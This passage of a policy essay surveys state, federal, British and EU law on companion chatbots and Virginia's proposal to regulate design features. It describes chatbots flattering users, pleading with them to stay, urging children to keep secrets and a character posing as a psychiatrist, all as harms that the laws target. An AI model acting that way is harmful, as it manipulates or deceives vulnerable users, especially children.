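Disclosing that a chatbot isn't a person is the easiest duty for a company to meet, and it does the least to address the features of companion chatbots. Marek confides in a chatbot precisely because he knows it isn't a person. Crisis rules do more because they require a company to act when the chatbot's acceptance becomes dangerous, though most let the company decide what a good response is.

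Connecticut's test could be very strict. A language model gives almost any sentence some probability, so a company can rarely prove that its chatbot is incapable of a bad reply. How strict the test is will depend largely on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable".

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, combines several of these approaches. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), companies must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a procedure for mental health crises, block sexual content for minors and prompt them to take breaks. JCOTS adds that the prompts come every three hours and that the sexual content rule applies to users the company knows are minors. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators, at the industry's request, exempted products such as smart speakers and video games. California went further in September 2026 with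 a law that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit.

New York's first companion law, passed in 2025, requires disclosure and reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or a relationship with the child. The banned features also include flattery, explicit material and encouragement to keep secrets. The attorney general can sue for damages and ask a court to shut down the chatbot or have its data destroyed.

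The ban on flattery addresses validation more directly than any disclosure could, but the wording may prohibit good designs along with bad ones. When Edda says she won't eat with thieves, she expresses a feeling and an opinion. If the law covers fictional characters the same way as assistants, a company might have to remove her boundary as well as her pleas to stay. The pause outside the story would then be the safest way to disagree with a child. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

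States are already suing chatbot companies under existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection rules, and eight more states did so in October. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May over a character called Emilie who presented herself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". These cases depend on what companies promised or what a character pretended to be, so they would do little about a companion that discloses that it is an AI and agrees with everything the user says. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of staff and that no technical agency exists to clarify vague rules.

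### Congress, Britain and the European Union

No federal law specifically on companion chatbots appears to be in force as of December 2026. The House passed a package on children's online safety on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The package's KIDS Act would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors information about crisis services and remind them to take a break after three hours. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless".

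The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would bar minors from AI companions and require all other users to verify their age. The SAFE BOTs Act, also federal, would instead require disclosures and breaks for minors, fund a four-year study of chatbots and children's mental health, and block states from legislating on the same matters. If Congress passed only the SAFE BOTs Act, it might override New York's stricter rules.

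A 2025 White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for this reason. The focus on children therefore reflects legal strategy as well as evidence, and it leaves adults such as Gwen with little protection beyond disclosure and crisis rules.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers content that users share, search services and pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in 2024 that the Act also covers chatbots that users create and share, including much of what Character.AI hosts. It does not always cover private chats with a company's own character. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties wouldn't restrict flattery or messages begging a user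 to stay, because neither is illegal.

The European Union has no law specifically for companion chatbots, but its AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit a person's age or disability and are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports a political agreement in spring 2026 to simplify parts of the Act before that date. The ban on manipulation might cover a companion that plays on a lonely child's guilt, but regulators would have to show that significant harm is likely, which is difficult while there is so little evidence on dependence.

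Existing European law has had some effect. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, partly because the app lacked proper age checks. Yet BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) finds that data protection rules work poorly for AI companions, and that consent is a weak legal basis for processing vulnerable people's intimate data. It also describes the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices as too outdated to protect consumers well online.

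### Virginia's case for regulating design

The JCOTS report grew out of two Virginia bills that legislators sent to the commission for study in 2026. One would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were capable of such things as erotic conversation or encouraging self-harm. The other covered chatbots in general. It would have required large companies to detect emotional dependence, act to reduce its risks, and report deaths and other serious incidents within 15 days. JCOTS recommends new legislation that targets "design features rather than content". Its reasoning is roughly as follows:

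1. The harms are linked to features such as sycophancy, simulated emotion and obstacles to leaving, which general assistants share with companion apps.
2. Even developers can't predict what a chatbot will write, so problematic replies are hard to prevent one by one.
3. Companies do choose the features, whether or not they intend the harm.
4. The law should therefore make safer features the default, and require companies to report what happens.

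JCOTS cites a British survey in which 79% of teenagers had used an AI companion and ChatGPT was the favourite. A law that covers only products sold as companions would miss most of this use. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms have tried to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. JCOTS would instead exempt a product if it passes a risk assessment or has built-in limits, such as no memory between conversations or a three-hour cap on sessions.

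Under the proposal, a chatbot would start with limited sycophancy, no simulated empathy and no romantic or sexual conversation. Adults could create an account and turn these features on. Everyone would get a break reminder every two hours, a summary of their use and an easy way to leave. Minors' accounts would have intimate features off and the strictest privacy settings, which parents could relax.

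Adjustable defaults are the best part of the plan, because they could have worked for both the man who missed Lily Rose and the user with the flirtatious "brother". But they do little to bring back the need for consent, since an adult who turns on romance gets the same compliant partner as before unless the law or the company also requires a stop word or lasting boundaries.

The line between design and content is also less clear than the recommendation implies. "No sexual conversation by default" is a rule about content, even if a company enforces it with a switch. A rule against obstructing users who try to leave is more clearly about design and easier to check. An inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count the replies that urge the user to stay, as researchers have done. JCOTS itself calls the policy solutions untested, but argues that legislators should act anyway and review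 the results after a year.

### Privacy, freedom and the next app

To treat children differently, a company has to find out who is a child, and every method makes mistakes. Character.AI's bankruptcy involved about 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Suppose an age estimator recognises 90% of minors and mistakes 5% of adults for children. (The error rates are invented.) It would

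- miss 2.1 million × 0.10 = 210,000 minors, and
- restrict 18.9 million × 0.05 = 945,000 adults.

A third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults, who would then have to prove their age with a document or a face scan. Many would hesitate to send either to a company that knows their sexual fantasies and might later sell its business. New York's law partly addresses this concern. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't need government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. A duty to detect emotional dependence, as in the Virginia bill, would create another privacy problem, because companies would have to analyse the conversations that users most want to keep private.

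The law also affects adults who haven't proved their age. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that the law can cover general assistants and that every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult. This hardly matters to someone asking about a recipe, but a widow who talks to a companion each evening could find that it stops expressing affection until she uploads her passport. She has a stronger objection than a teenager does, because she can weigh the risks herself. She has less reason to object to a stop word or an honest farewell, since these are unlikely to take away anything she wants.

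Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans have failed on social media, and that differing state laws will burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls depend on a parent who has the time to use them and whom the child can trust. A gay teenager who uses a chatbot character to explore what he wants may be safer if his father can't see what his chats are about.

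Whether an American law survives may depend on the First Amendment, which protects a right to receive speech as well as to speak. Users might therefore challenge a restriction even if chatbots have no rights. JCOTS thinks it is too early to know whether such cases will come. In the Setzer lawsuit in 2025, the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. A law that forbids a chatbot to express opinions seems more open to challenge than one that requires a working exit button, because enforcing it depends on what the chatbot's words mean.

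Users can also leave for an app with fewer rules. Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied moved their companions to another platform when guardrails changed, and apps that advertise abusive role play are easy to find. Whether a limit still does good depends on how many people leave and where they go. Suppose an app seriously harms 10 in every 10,000 users a year, that a new limit reduces this to 4, and that a less moderated rival harms 20. The limit reduces harm overall only if the share of users who switch to the rival is below

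(10 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 0.375, or 37.5%.

These rates are invented, and they assume that the people who leave are typical. Those who leave may be the ones who most wanted what the limit removed, and they may face more danger on the rival app than its average user. A law that binds every company in a state narrows the gap between apps, but a small developer abroad may ignore it. Few people will leave a companion they have used for two years because it lets them say goodnight, so companies can keep more users by choosing limits like this one, which users have reason to accept.
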